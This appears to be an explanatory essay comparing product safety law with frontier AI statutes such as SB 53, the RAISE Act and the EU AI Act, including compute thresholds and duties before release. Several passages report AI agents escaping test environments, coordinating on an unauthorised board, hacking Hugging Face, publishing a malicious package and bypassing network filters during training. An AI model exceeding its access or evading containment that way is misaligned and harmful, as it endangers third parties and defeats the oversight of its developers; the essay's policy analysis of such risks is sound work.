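# Consumer Product Regulation and Frontier AI Rules: Do They Differ in Kind?

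## Product safety regulation, frontier AI rules and the claim that they differ in kind

Product safety regulation sets safety duties for the makers and sellers of goods and gives authorities the power to test, stop and withdraw those goods. It covers toys, cots, power tools and cars, with stricter branches for medicines and aircraft. Frontier AI rules are much newer and consist of legal duties, some enacted and some only proposed, for companies that develop frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, and statutes usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them.

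People who favour frontier AI rules often say they only want AI to be regulated like other dangerous products. Some opponents reply that AI is too general to regulate as a product, and others that worldwide limits on AI would require powers that no product regulator has. Both replies imply that the two bodies of law differ in kind. Product law covers what triggers the rules, what they require, how makers prove compliance, how authorities respond to accidents, who pays for harm, and how the rules work across borders. AI rules could match product law on some of these points and differ on others, so the claim that they differ in kind is hard to judge as a whole.

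### The Tegmark–Ball debate

Late in 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, debated Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The institute had just published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. According to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark complained that there are "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence in the US" and asked that AI be treated like other industries. Ball answered that comparisons between AI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines in the US, "are not really very good".

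Ball opened by arguing against a ban on superintelligence. A statute would have to define the term, he said, and any definition would also cover systems that most people would want, such as one that solves open problems in mathematics and speeds up science. Tegmark replied that the law need not define it. Legislators would list the harms they will not accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons, and the company would have to convince independent experts that its system will not cause them. Ball called this a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed. Tegmark was therefore proposing approval before release, but he also said that nobody could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, and that waiting twenty years for one would be fine. An approval system works as a moratorium for as long as no applicant can pass it, so "the same as medicines" is a slightly misleading description of what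 he wanted for the most extreme systems.

Tegmark relied on the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, which he said had maimed more than 100,000 American babies. His figure is far too high, but the real history supports his argument better. The drug injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide, and few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence and the agency did not approve the drug in those years.

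Ball made three arguments against an "FDA for AI". First, he said that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about turbines, alloys and management procedures, not for proof that its plane will never crash, and he doubted that anyone can yet make comparable statements about a general-purpose model. Second, he argued that a regulator of something so general would acquire very broad authority, which industries threatened by AI would use to block it, for instance by demanding proof that a model will not eliminate jobs. Third, he argued that approval regimes keep the assumptions of their founding years. The FDA built its trials around average effects in large populations, which Ball thinks suits modern medicine badly because one patient's cancer differs from another's. He would rather treat AI as the US has treated computers, software and the internet, with controls at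 physical choke points such as the companies that synthesise DNA to order.

He did not oppose all rules. He expected standards to emerge over a decade or more, after experience and lawsuits. He conceded that lawsuits handle the largest disasters poorly, because the damages would exceed anything a company could pay. Tegmark accepted that learning from accidents had worked for fire and cars, but thought it a bad strategy for any technology where even one mistake is too many.

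The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had signed the institute's statement but disliked the idea of an FDA-like regulator. Supporters use this analogy first, which seemed to him to support Ball's view that the petition would be hard to turn into good policy.

### Is the sandwich claim true?

A sandwich sold in the US is subject to many laws. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids the sale of adulterated or misbranded food, and the label on a packaged sandwich must declare any of the nine major allergens it contains. A restaurant needs a permit from a state or local health department, whose inspectors typically work from a version of the FDA's model Food Code. That code requires cooks to keep cold fillings at 41°F (5°C) or below. The responsible federal agency even depends on the type of sandwich, with the FDA overseeing closed ham sandwiches and the Department of Agriculture overseeing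 the makers of meat-heavy open-faced ones. Inspectors check the kitchen before it opens, but nobody approves each sandwich.

When Tegmark spoke, California's governor had signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but it had not yet taken effect. A year later, there are more frontier AI rules.

| Rule | Jurisdiction | Status, early December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
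| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Union | In force | Duties apply from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | California | In force | Signed September 2025; in effect from 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted, not yet in full effect | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted | Enacted by October 2026 |
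| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States, federal | Bill, in committee | Introduced 23 July 2026 |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) includes Illinois, along with California and New York, among the states that have enacted frontier AI oversight. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the federal bill, which has sponsors from both parties, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

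CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine state, European and voluntary frontier AI schemes and finds four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. The most demanding state bills failed, while those that resemble AI companies' existing practices became law.

So by a simple count of rules, Tegmark was right in 2025 and would be right today. He also made the stronger claim that America had no binding rules on AI "for anything", and Ball replied that there were tons of them. Ball meant general law, under which a company whose model injures someone can face a civil suit like any other company. For example, on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack in July in which the company's models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a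 platform for sharing AI models. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state relies on public nuisance and on a statute against unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. But general law also applies to sandwich shops, so it cannot close the gap Tegmark pointed to. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53, the only frontier statute then in force in the US, did not cover the attack.

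Tegmark's most serious point was that a company could release a superintelligent system without first having to satisfy anyone. This remains largely true in the US. The state laws work mainly through disclosure, and an executive order of June 2026 gave developers only a voluntary way to show models to the government before release. Federal officials can still intervene, however. CSIS records an export control directive of 12 June 2026 that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. But frontier developers need nothing comparable to the permit a kitchen must have before it serves food, so on this reading Tegmark's sandwich comparison still holds under the new statutes.

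The list may change. The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The FRONTIER Act would be a statute, and as introduced it would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this clause targets.

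Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, has since changed her position. Her outline of 19 November would displace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, although Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) found no new bill text a week later. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which Democrats will control both chambers.

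California may well go further on its own. On 18 November the state published recommendations for safety standards, emergency powers and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). It also still has to decide how to implement SB 53, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those decisions to matter well beyond the state.

### Ordinary goods, approved goods and the comparison class

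Most household goods do not need approval before sale, contrary to Tegmark's claim that pharma "and every other industry" must win it. In the US, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most of these goods. It writes mandatory standards for some products, supports voluntary ones for others, studies injuries and coordinates recalls. *AI-Relevant Regulation*, an overview by a writer who disclaims any expertise, reports that children's products must pass tests at a CPSC-accepted laboratory before they can be sold. It adds that makers of general-use products under a CPSC safety rule self-certify, which means they design their own testing programme, can run it in-house and issue their own certificate. For both groups, makers and sellers must report serious hazards to the agency immediately.

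The European Union's counterpart is the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024. It requires businesses to place only safe products on the market, and it applies to consumer goods, or particular hazards, that no more specific EU law covers. National authorities check goods already on sale (market surveillance) and warn one another of dangerous ones through a shared alert system called Safety Gate. Businesses must also consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where its nature calls for it, so European product law already provides for goods whose behaviour changes after sale. The regulation does not cover food or medicines, which have their own rules.

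Medicines and aircraft belong to a smaller group of products that need pre-market approval, meaning a regulator must accept the evidence before they can be sold. In the US, the FDA approves medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. In the EU, the European Commission authorises many new medicines on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies aircraft designs. Tegmark also put cars in this group, which is correct for Europe, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

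Much of the debate was a disagreement about the comparison class, meaning the set of existing regimes against which someone judges AI rules. A law that barred the sale of any frontier model until an agency had accepted evidence of its safety would be drastic compared with the rules for toasters but routine compared with those for new antibiotics. It would look unheard of compared with the rules for spreadsheet programs, which is roughly Ball's comparison, although the FDA does review software inside some medical devices, so software as such has never been exempt. SB 53 is likewise lax compared with the testing of children's cots and heavy compared with the rules for word processors. People can describe all these rules accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about whether frontier AI rules are normal.

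AI companies also choose their comparisons. According to the L.A. Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have likened AI safeguards to better roads and the enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws. These measures are part of car safety, but they fall mostly on drivers and governments. Car safety regulation also includes vehicle standards, which fall on the manufacturer.

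Tegmark sorts technologies by how bad the worst accident could be, which puts frontier AI beside medicines, reactors and weapons. Ball sorts them by generality, which puts it beside computers, because neither a computer nor a language model has a single intended use to test it against. Medicines can do severe harm but have narrow uses, while computers have endless uses, any one of which rarely causes a catastrophe. If frontier models combine severity with generality, neither class fits them well. Industrial chemicals are perhaps the closest match, since they are widely useful and sometimes lethal, and the law regulates them largely substance by substance and use by use.

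How much weight severity deserves is partly an empirical question, and Ball and Tegmark disagreed sharply on it. Asked for his probability of doom from AI, Ball said 0.01 per cent, a number he later said he had made up on the spot because he thinks the concept is unserious. Yet he has changed his position when evidence of danger became concrete. He opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but supported SB 53 a year later. In between, OpenAI had released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and its results on biology and cyber tasks persuaded him that an AI model could now plausibly lead to a pandemic. Ball apparently accepts Tegmark's criterion to some degree but disputes how far frontier AI has met it.

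### A test for a difference in kind

A workable test is to examine each part of a rule separately. A frontier AI rule differs in kind from existing regulation if one of its working parts has no counterpart in any existing regime, or has a counterpart that cannot serve its purpose for AI. Any other difference, however large, is one of degree.

The test allows comparison with "any existing regime", so toys, medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants all count. This prevents either side from winning by choosing a convenient comparison. It also tilts the result towards "degree", because someone who searches enough regimes will nearly always find a rough counterpart for anything. The second half of the test partly corrects for this. A recall, for instance, is meant to get a dangerous item out of people's hands. If an AI law provided for a "recall" but saved copies of the model kept running, the counterpart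 would exist in name only. Applying the phrase "cannot do its job" takes judgement, and it has to mean more than "does it imperfectly", since many owners ignore recalls of ordinary goods.

A finding that an AI rule differs only in degree from existing regulation also needs to name the regime used for the comparison. Telling a software company that its duty is no heavier than a nuclear operator's is very different from telling it that the duty is no heavier than a toymaker's.

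A child's cot and a hosted chatbot are an easy case. A hosted chatbot runs on the developer's servers, and its users only send it messages and read the replies.

Cots and chatbots both have a clear moment of first supply, when a shop sells the cot or a company opens the service to the public, but the legal requirements differ a good deal. A US federal standard limits the gap between a cot's slats to 2⅜ inches (6 cm) and has kept traditional drop-side cots off the market since 2011, while California's SB 53 leaves the developer to write its own safety framework. SB 53's approach is looser and vaguer, but drug regulators also have no single fixed number for acceptable side effects. A cot also needs a passing result from an accepted laboratory, which California does not require for a chatbot.

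A chatbot is easier to deal with after an accident than a cot, because its developer can change or withdraw the service for every user at once, whereas a cot maker has to find thousands of families, many of whom will never answer the recall letter. Injured people can sue either company. Ball noted that OpenAI and Google already faced such suits over chatbots, and he expected the companies to lose some of them. Customs officers can hold a container of cots at the border, but a chatbot arrives as data, so a foreign authority has to fine the company or block access, as it would with a gambling website.

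Each of these parts has a counterpart that can do its job, at least when the harm falls on the chatbot's own users. The two sets of rules differ in degree, and each goes further than the other in some respects.

The case was easy partly because the company had supplied the chatbot to someone. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had not released one of the models involved, and the breach began during an internal test, according to Roll Call's account, which Broadband Breakfast cites. A cot still in the factory has no comparable way of harming a stranger, and a law that begins to apply at the first sale would not have covered that model.

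## What brings the rules into force: selling a product or building a model

### The first sale as a trigger

European product law starts to apply to a cot when the maker or importer places it on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, whether for payment or free. Each cot is placed on the market individually, so one still in the maker's warehouse is not yet on the market. Neither is a prototype displayed at a trade fair. If the cot comes from abroad, the importer takes on some of the maker's duties, and customs officers can stop the shipment. American law starts slightly earlier. The Consumer Product Safety Act forbids companies to sell, import or distribute goods that break a safety rule. It also forbids manufacturing them "for sale", though a company that builds such a cot only to study how it collapses breaks no rule.

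Applying the rules at first sale suits ordinary goods because they are almost harmless to the public until someone uses them. A cot with badly spaced slats cannot trap a child while it is flat-packed in a warehouse. A first sale is also easy to observe, and it identifies a company to hold responsible. Applying the rules only then leaves designers free to build dangerous prototypes, which they have to do to learn what fails.

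Factories and storage sites can be dangerous too. In May 2000 a fireworks depot in the Dutch city of Enschede exploded and killed 23 people. Separate laws cover that kind of danger, such as the EU's Seveso directive, which applies to a site once it holds more than a set tonnage of listed hazardous substances, whether or not the operator ever sells any. Dangerous goods therefore fall under two bodies of law, one for the product and one for the site, each with its own trigger. Frontier AI statutes combine both kinds of duty in one text, which may be part of why people disagree about whether they are product rules.

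Some product law applies from first use instead of first sale. The EU's machinery rules cover a company that builds a machine for its own use, so a bakery that designs its own dough mixer and never sells one must meet the same safety requirements as a firm that sells mixers. This rule is probably product law's closest equivalent to a duty on a developer's internal use of its own model.

### Compute and revenue thresholds

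Whether a frontier AI law applies depends first on the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained such a model or started a training run intending to use that much computation. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold for companies that develop, deploy or operate frontier models in the state, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and Illinois uses it too.

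The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that a model below that threshold can still qualify. The European Commission may designate one on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

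A common rule of thumb gives a model's training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network (one multiplication and one addition) and about four on the way back, when it works out how to adjust each parameter. For a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) and twenty trillion training tokens (2×10^13), the sum is:

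6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP

This model's training compute is 20 per cent above the American line and twelve times the European one. With fifteen trillion tokens, it would be 9×10^25, which is below the American line but nine times the European one. If the developer then used another 2×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1×10^26 would be above the American line again, because California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total also depends on the model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those enter the calculation. A trillion-parameter model that used a tenth of them at a time would need 1.2×10^25 operations for twenty trillion tokens, so only the European rule would apply to it automatically.

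A developer can estimate computation before training begins, and so knows in advance whether a law based on it will apply. Legislators could instead have based the rules on what a model can do, but Belfield (2024) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn this only after training, or even after release.

The measure is weak because it stands in for capability, which itself stands in for risk. The most thorough critique is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the 2025 debate, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. They note that no finding in machine learning shows that models become especially likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 training operations. They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding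 although it was almost certainly below that threshold. Models of this type improve when they use more computation on each answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

Even how to count the computation used in training is uncertain. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or computation lost when a training run crashes and restarts. They also ask what should happen if a developer uses a better design discovered by a large model to train a small but powerful model that falls below the threshold. States can settle these questions, but they may settle them differently.

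Product law already uses rough numerical triggers. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company must register a substance once it makes or imports a tonne of it a year, even though a tonne of one substance can be far more dangerous than a tonne of another. But a compute threshold goes out of date in a way that a tonnage threshold does not, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, while the toxicity of a tonne of benzene stays the same.

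Legislators have tried to allow for this, sometimes by widening coverage and sometimes by narrowing it. California's failed SB 1047 at first also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A later draft dropped that clause and excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The federal FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it, would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. The department could therefore keep the law from covering harmless models as computation gets cheaper, but could not extend it to small models that become dangerous.

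The state laws add a second threshold, based on the company's size. California defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and most of the heavier duties apply only to these companies. New York originally defined large developers by computation but switched to revenue when it amended its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

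| Rule | Model threshold | Company threshold | Examples of duties that do not wait for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the line |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of internal-use risk |
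| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | File a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 (engrossed text) | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee; send the state summaries of internal-use risk |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee; report internal-use risk |

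The revenue threshold spares small companies, but it also applies the heavier duties only to companies with past sales. If a well-funded laboratory trained an extremely powerful model and sold nothing, California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not owe the state a safety framework or any account of its internal use. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced roughly this plan when it said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap but not close it, because it also requires some revenue. This looks like a flaw, since a company without customers can only use its model internally.

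### Duties on models that nobody has released

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations in SB 53. Only one of them, publishing a transparency report on each new model, depends on the developer deploying the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for helping to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to a testing company without publishing the report.

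The other duties apply whether or not the developer has released the model. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer decides to use a model "extensively internally", protects unreleased model weights from theft, and handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The state keeps these summaries out of public records.

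California's rule applies earlier than most product law but imposes much lighter duties. The developer makes the assessment, writes the summary and can choose the timetable, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the use. By comparison, the bakery with the home-made mixer has to meet actual safety requirements.

Illinois goes further, at least on paper. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The official text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has a section on disclosure by large developers, and the federal FRONTIER Act contains a ban nearly identical to the one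 in Illinois. The federal filing is closer to the registration that drug factories and food plants make with the FDA than to a licence, because it asks only for the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the bill's filing clause gives officials no ground for rejecting it.

Release still matters for a company based outside California, New York and Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that those states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there. The laws would be hard to apply to a company that trains its models abroad and offers them to nobody in those states.

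The EU AI Act stays closer to product law in what brings its rules into force. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on a "provider", a company that develops a model and places it on the European market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. But some duties apply earlier to companies that plan to put a model on the market. They must notify the Commission soon after they learn that the model will cross the compute threshold, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run. The Act usually doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only in-house.

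### Harm before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) of the research group AI Impacts argues that release is the wrong place for rules to start. He describes a pattern he noticed in many policy proposals, which he calls the product safety model, in which a company builds a system, evaluates the finished result, and then either deploys it or sends it back for more work. The model assumes that nearly all the harm from an unsafe system comes after deployment. Korzekwa accepts that this is true of most technology, since a faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road.

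Korzekwa gives two reasons why the product safety model fails for advanced AI. First, tests do not reliably predict how an AI system will behave once deployed. Second, AI can do serious harm while its developer is still building and testing it, which bears on what brings the rules into force. Developers train AI systems to pursue goals in the real world, and this rewards planning and using whatever the system can find. A system that is good at this may discover that access it was never meant to have would help it reach its goals. Containing it is difficult because people fall for simple deceptions and malware can spread without any intelligence. Korzekwa cites the Morris worm of 1988, which within a day hit an estimated 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected to the internet. The product safety model protects the public by giving influence only to systems that have passed a check, and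 this does not work if a system can take influence for itself.

Korzekwa's evidence was thin at the time. One of his examples was a game-playing program that found a bug and used it to run up points, which hurt nobody. Another was the Morris worm, which a student wrote and which involved no AI, though it does show that software can do widespread damage without being sold. Korzekwa also says he is not an expert on product safety law and that product-style rules may well be part of a good system.

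The evidence is much stronger now. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

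On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), one model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

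These cases confirm the central part of Korzekwa's argument, that a model can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it. They give weaker support to his picture of AI that seeks influence in general. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, and Anthropic's cases were partly due to human error in setting up the tests. But a narrow goal was enough to lead OpenAI's agents into another company's systems, which is the mechanism Korzekwa described. The damage, however, fell far short of the catastrophe that worries him most.

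In both cases the evaluation itself was the dangerous activity, which is a harder problem for the product safety model. Crash-testing a car does not endanger people outside the laboratory. An approval system for AI would require more testing of dangerous abilities such as hacking, so it would add to the danger unless it also set rules for containing the tests. Even a rule that took effect at evaluation might be too late. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network filtering and queried an outside chatbot. This did little harm, but it happened before the model had reached any final test.

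SB 53 probably failed to cover the July attack because the attack did too little harm, not because of the law's trigger. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, and the duties on internal use already applied to large developers. But the statute defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack fell far below both thresholds.

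### Regimes that begin before anyone sells anything

Prototypes in other industries have harmed strangers too. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. But Uber had chosen to put the car on a public road, whereas OpenAI had meant to keep its models offline. A laboratory escape is a closer parallel. In 1978, smallpox virus from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked on the floor above.

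Several existing regimes deal with this kind of danger and start well before any sale:

- A US drug company must apply to the FDA before it gives a new drug to human volunteers, and the agency has 30 days to object. Making the compound and studying it in the laboratory need no such permission.
- An American aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly a prototype, usually with limits on flying over crowded areas. It can design and build the prototype without one.
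- US laboratories must register with the federal government before they possess certain dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola virus. Separate biosafety rules require a committee to approve some genetic experiments before they begin, but these bind mainly institutions that receive federal research money.
- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license the construction of a reactor. It also licenses about thirty research and test reactors, most of them at universities, which do not sell electricity.

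None of these is a consumer product rule. The rules on drug trials come closest, because the same agency later decides whether the public can buy the drug. But a company does not need the Consumer Product Safety Commission's permission to have its engineers ride a prototype electric scooter, although it must still give them a safe workplace.

Rules for medicines, aircraft, pathogens and reactors also take effect before sale, and this works in each case, so AI rules that do the same do not differ in kind in that respect. But people who say they want AI treated like any other product cannot cite toys or toasters as precedents here. They have to define "product" broadly enough to include medicines and reactors, which are among the most heavily regulated things there are. The AI laws enacted in the United States are much weaker than these regimes, because a developer only has to file documents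 and does not have to wait for an answer.

Under Belfield's proposal, developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting. He compares this with the approval that regulators already require for some high-risk biology experiments and rocket launches, and with the safety cases for nuclear plants. He thinks the burden would be small because the few companies that can afford such runs do them only once or twice a year and already plan them carefully.

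The comparison is weaker in one respect, because regulators of human trials and test flights know that the danger begins with the first dose or the take-off. A model's dangerous properties may emerge partway through training, when, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, they are hardest to assess. To act before then, a regulator has to act at the start of the run, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Nuclear regulators also give permission before the hazard exists, but engineers can calculate a good deal about a reactor from its drawings. Drug regulators know much less in advance, so they have drugs tested on a few dozen volunteers first and more people later. An AI rule could similarly limit a new model's access to tools and networks at first and widen it as evidence comes in.

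### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this difficulty by applying the rules once a company itself crosses a threshold, whatever models it is building. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because the clause measures spending, it would cover the laboratory with no customers that California's revenue threshold does not.

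They argue that some of the worst risks are not properties of a model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models, each below any compute threshold, that together have a greater effect than one large model. METR's account of the July attack, published a year later, gives this some support, because much of what went wrong came from how a large number of agents communicated and worked together.

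A company-based rule also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and recombine models, so a duty to report on each new one could lead to disputes about which models are new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on any major new capability they find in anything they are training, storing or running, and also whenever they make a major decision that could add serious risk.

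They reject the opposite approach, in which the rules depend on how people use AI. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influenced decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. As they read it, a small business could have needed both just to advertise a job on social media. Users also can't be expected to detect deception that a model learned in training.

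Their main precedent is finance. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, so American law regulates much of banking at the level of the institution, with stricter rules for larger banks. They contrast this with medicines. Drug law starts from the individual drug, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the company does later.

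Drug law differs less from AI law than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The FDA registers and inspects drug factories, and US law treats a drug as adulterated if the factory did not follow good manufacturing practice, even when nothing is wrong with the pills. Factory conduct matters a great deal in practice. In 2018 regulators found a probable carcinogen in valsartan, a common blood-pressure medicine, after a Chinese manufacturer changed its production process. Drug regulation therefore combines product approval with company supervision, and AI law could do the same. SB 53 already does so to some extent. A model threshold brings a company under the law, and many of the duties then concern how the company runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

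Supervising companies is an old idea, but it usually begins when a company deals with the public. A bank needs a charter because it takes deposits, and a drug factory registers because it makes medicines for sale. It is hard to name a safety regime triggered by research spending alone. Research reactors and pathogen laboratories are better precedents for rules on building a model, since they are supervised for what they hold and do, even though they sell nothing.

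Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies to stay under the threshold, but they think courts and regulators could handle this with existing tools, such as the tests of common control in banking law. They are less confident about the second, which is that dangerous capabilities might spread to models that small companies and individuals can build or copy. A rule for the few largest developers will not cover those models, so the law might have to restrict who may possess or use a powerful model. Pathogen rules already restrict possession, but they apply to a limited number of laboratories. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that doing the same for AI models would seriously threaten personal liberty, and they doubt that it would work without close cooperation between countries.

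## How the rules define "safe enough"

Once a rule applies to a product or model, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. No safety law demands zero risk, since every car and most medicines would fail that standard. Regulators set the limit in several ways, depending partly on how much they know about past accidents.

### Unreasonable risk and voluntary standards

For most American household goods, the test is whether a product presents an "unreasonable risk of injury". The U.S. Congress's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), the current text of a 1972 law, sets no numerical threshold for that risk. Before the CPSC makes a rule, it must consider how serious the danger is, how many products the rule would cover, how much the public needs them, and how the rule would affect their usefulness, price and availability. It must also find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship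 to the costs and that no lighter requirement would reduce the risk enough. It can ban a product only if no feasible standard would protect the public. In practice, a risk is roughly unreasonable when a manufacturer could reduce it at a cost justified by the benefits.

In most cases, the CPSC must defer to voluntary standards, which private industry mostly drafts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018). The agency can impose its own standard only if the voluntary one would not reduce the risk enough or too few companies would follow it. Voluntary standards preserve what an industry has learned from injuries, and according to CPSC's *You Can Help*, companies new to a product rely on them for that knowledge. Enforcement is weaker; in 2012 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found no routine tracking of compliance, although industry participants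 believed compliance was high.

Congress has ended this deference for cots, high chairs and other durable infant products. The *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act*, named after a toddler who died when a portable cot collapsed, requires the CPSC to make the voluntary standards for these products binding or write stricter versions.

In the EU, by contrast, legislation states "essential requirements" in broad terms, and European standards bodies turn them into measurements. The toy directive, for example, requires that toys not endanger children who use them as intended or in a foreseeable way. The standard EN 71 makes part of this concrete by requiring that no toy for a child under three, and no part that comes off it, fit inside a test cylinder roughly the size of a young child's throat. EN 71 is a harmonised standard, meaning that the European Commission asked for it and has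 published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a toy meeting such a standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A toymaker may ignore the standard but must then show in some other way that the toy is safe.

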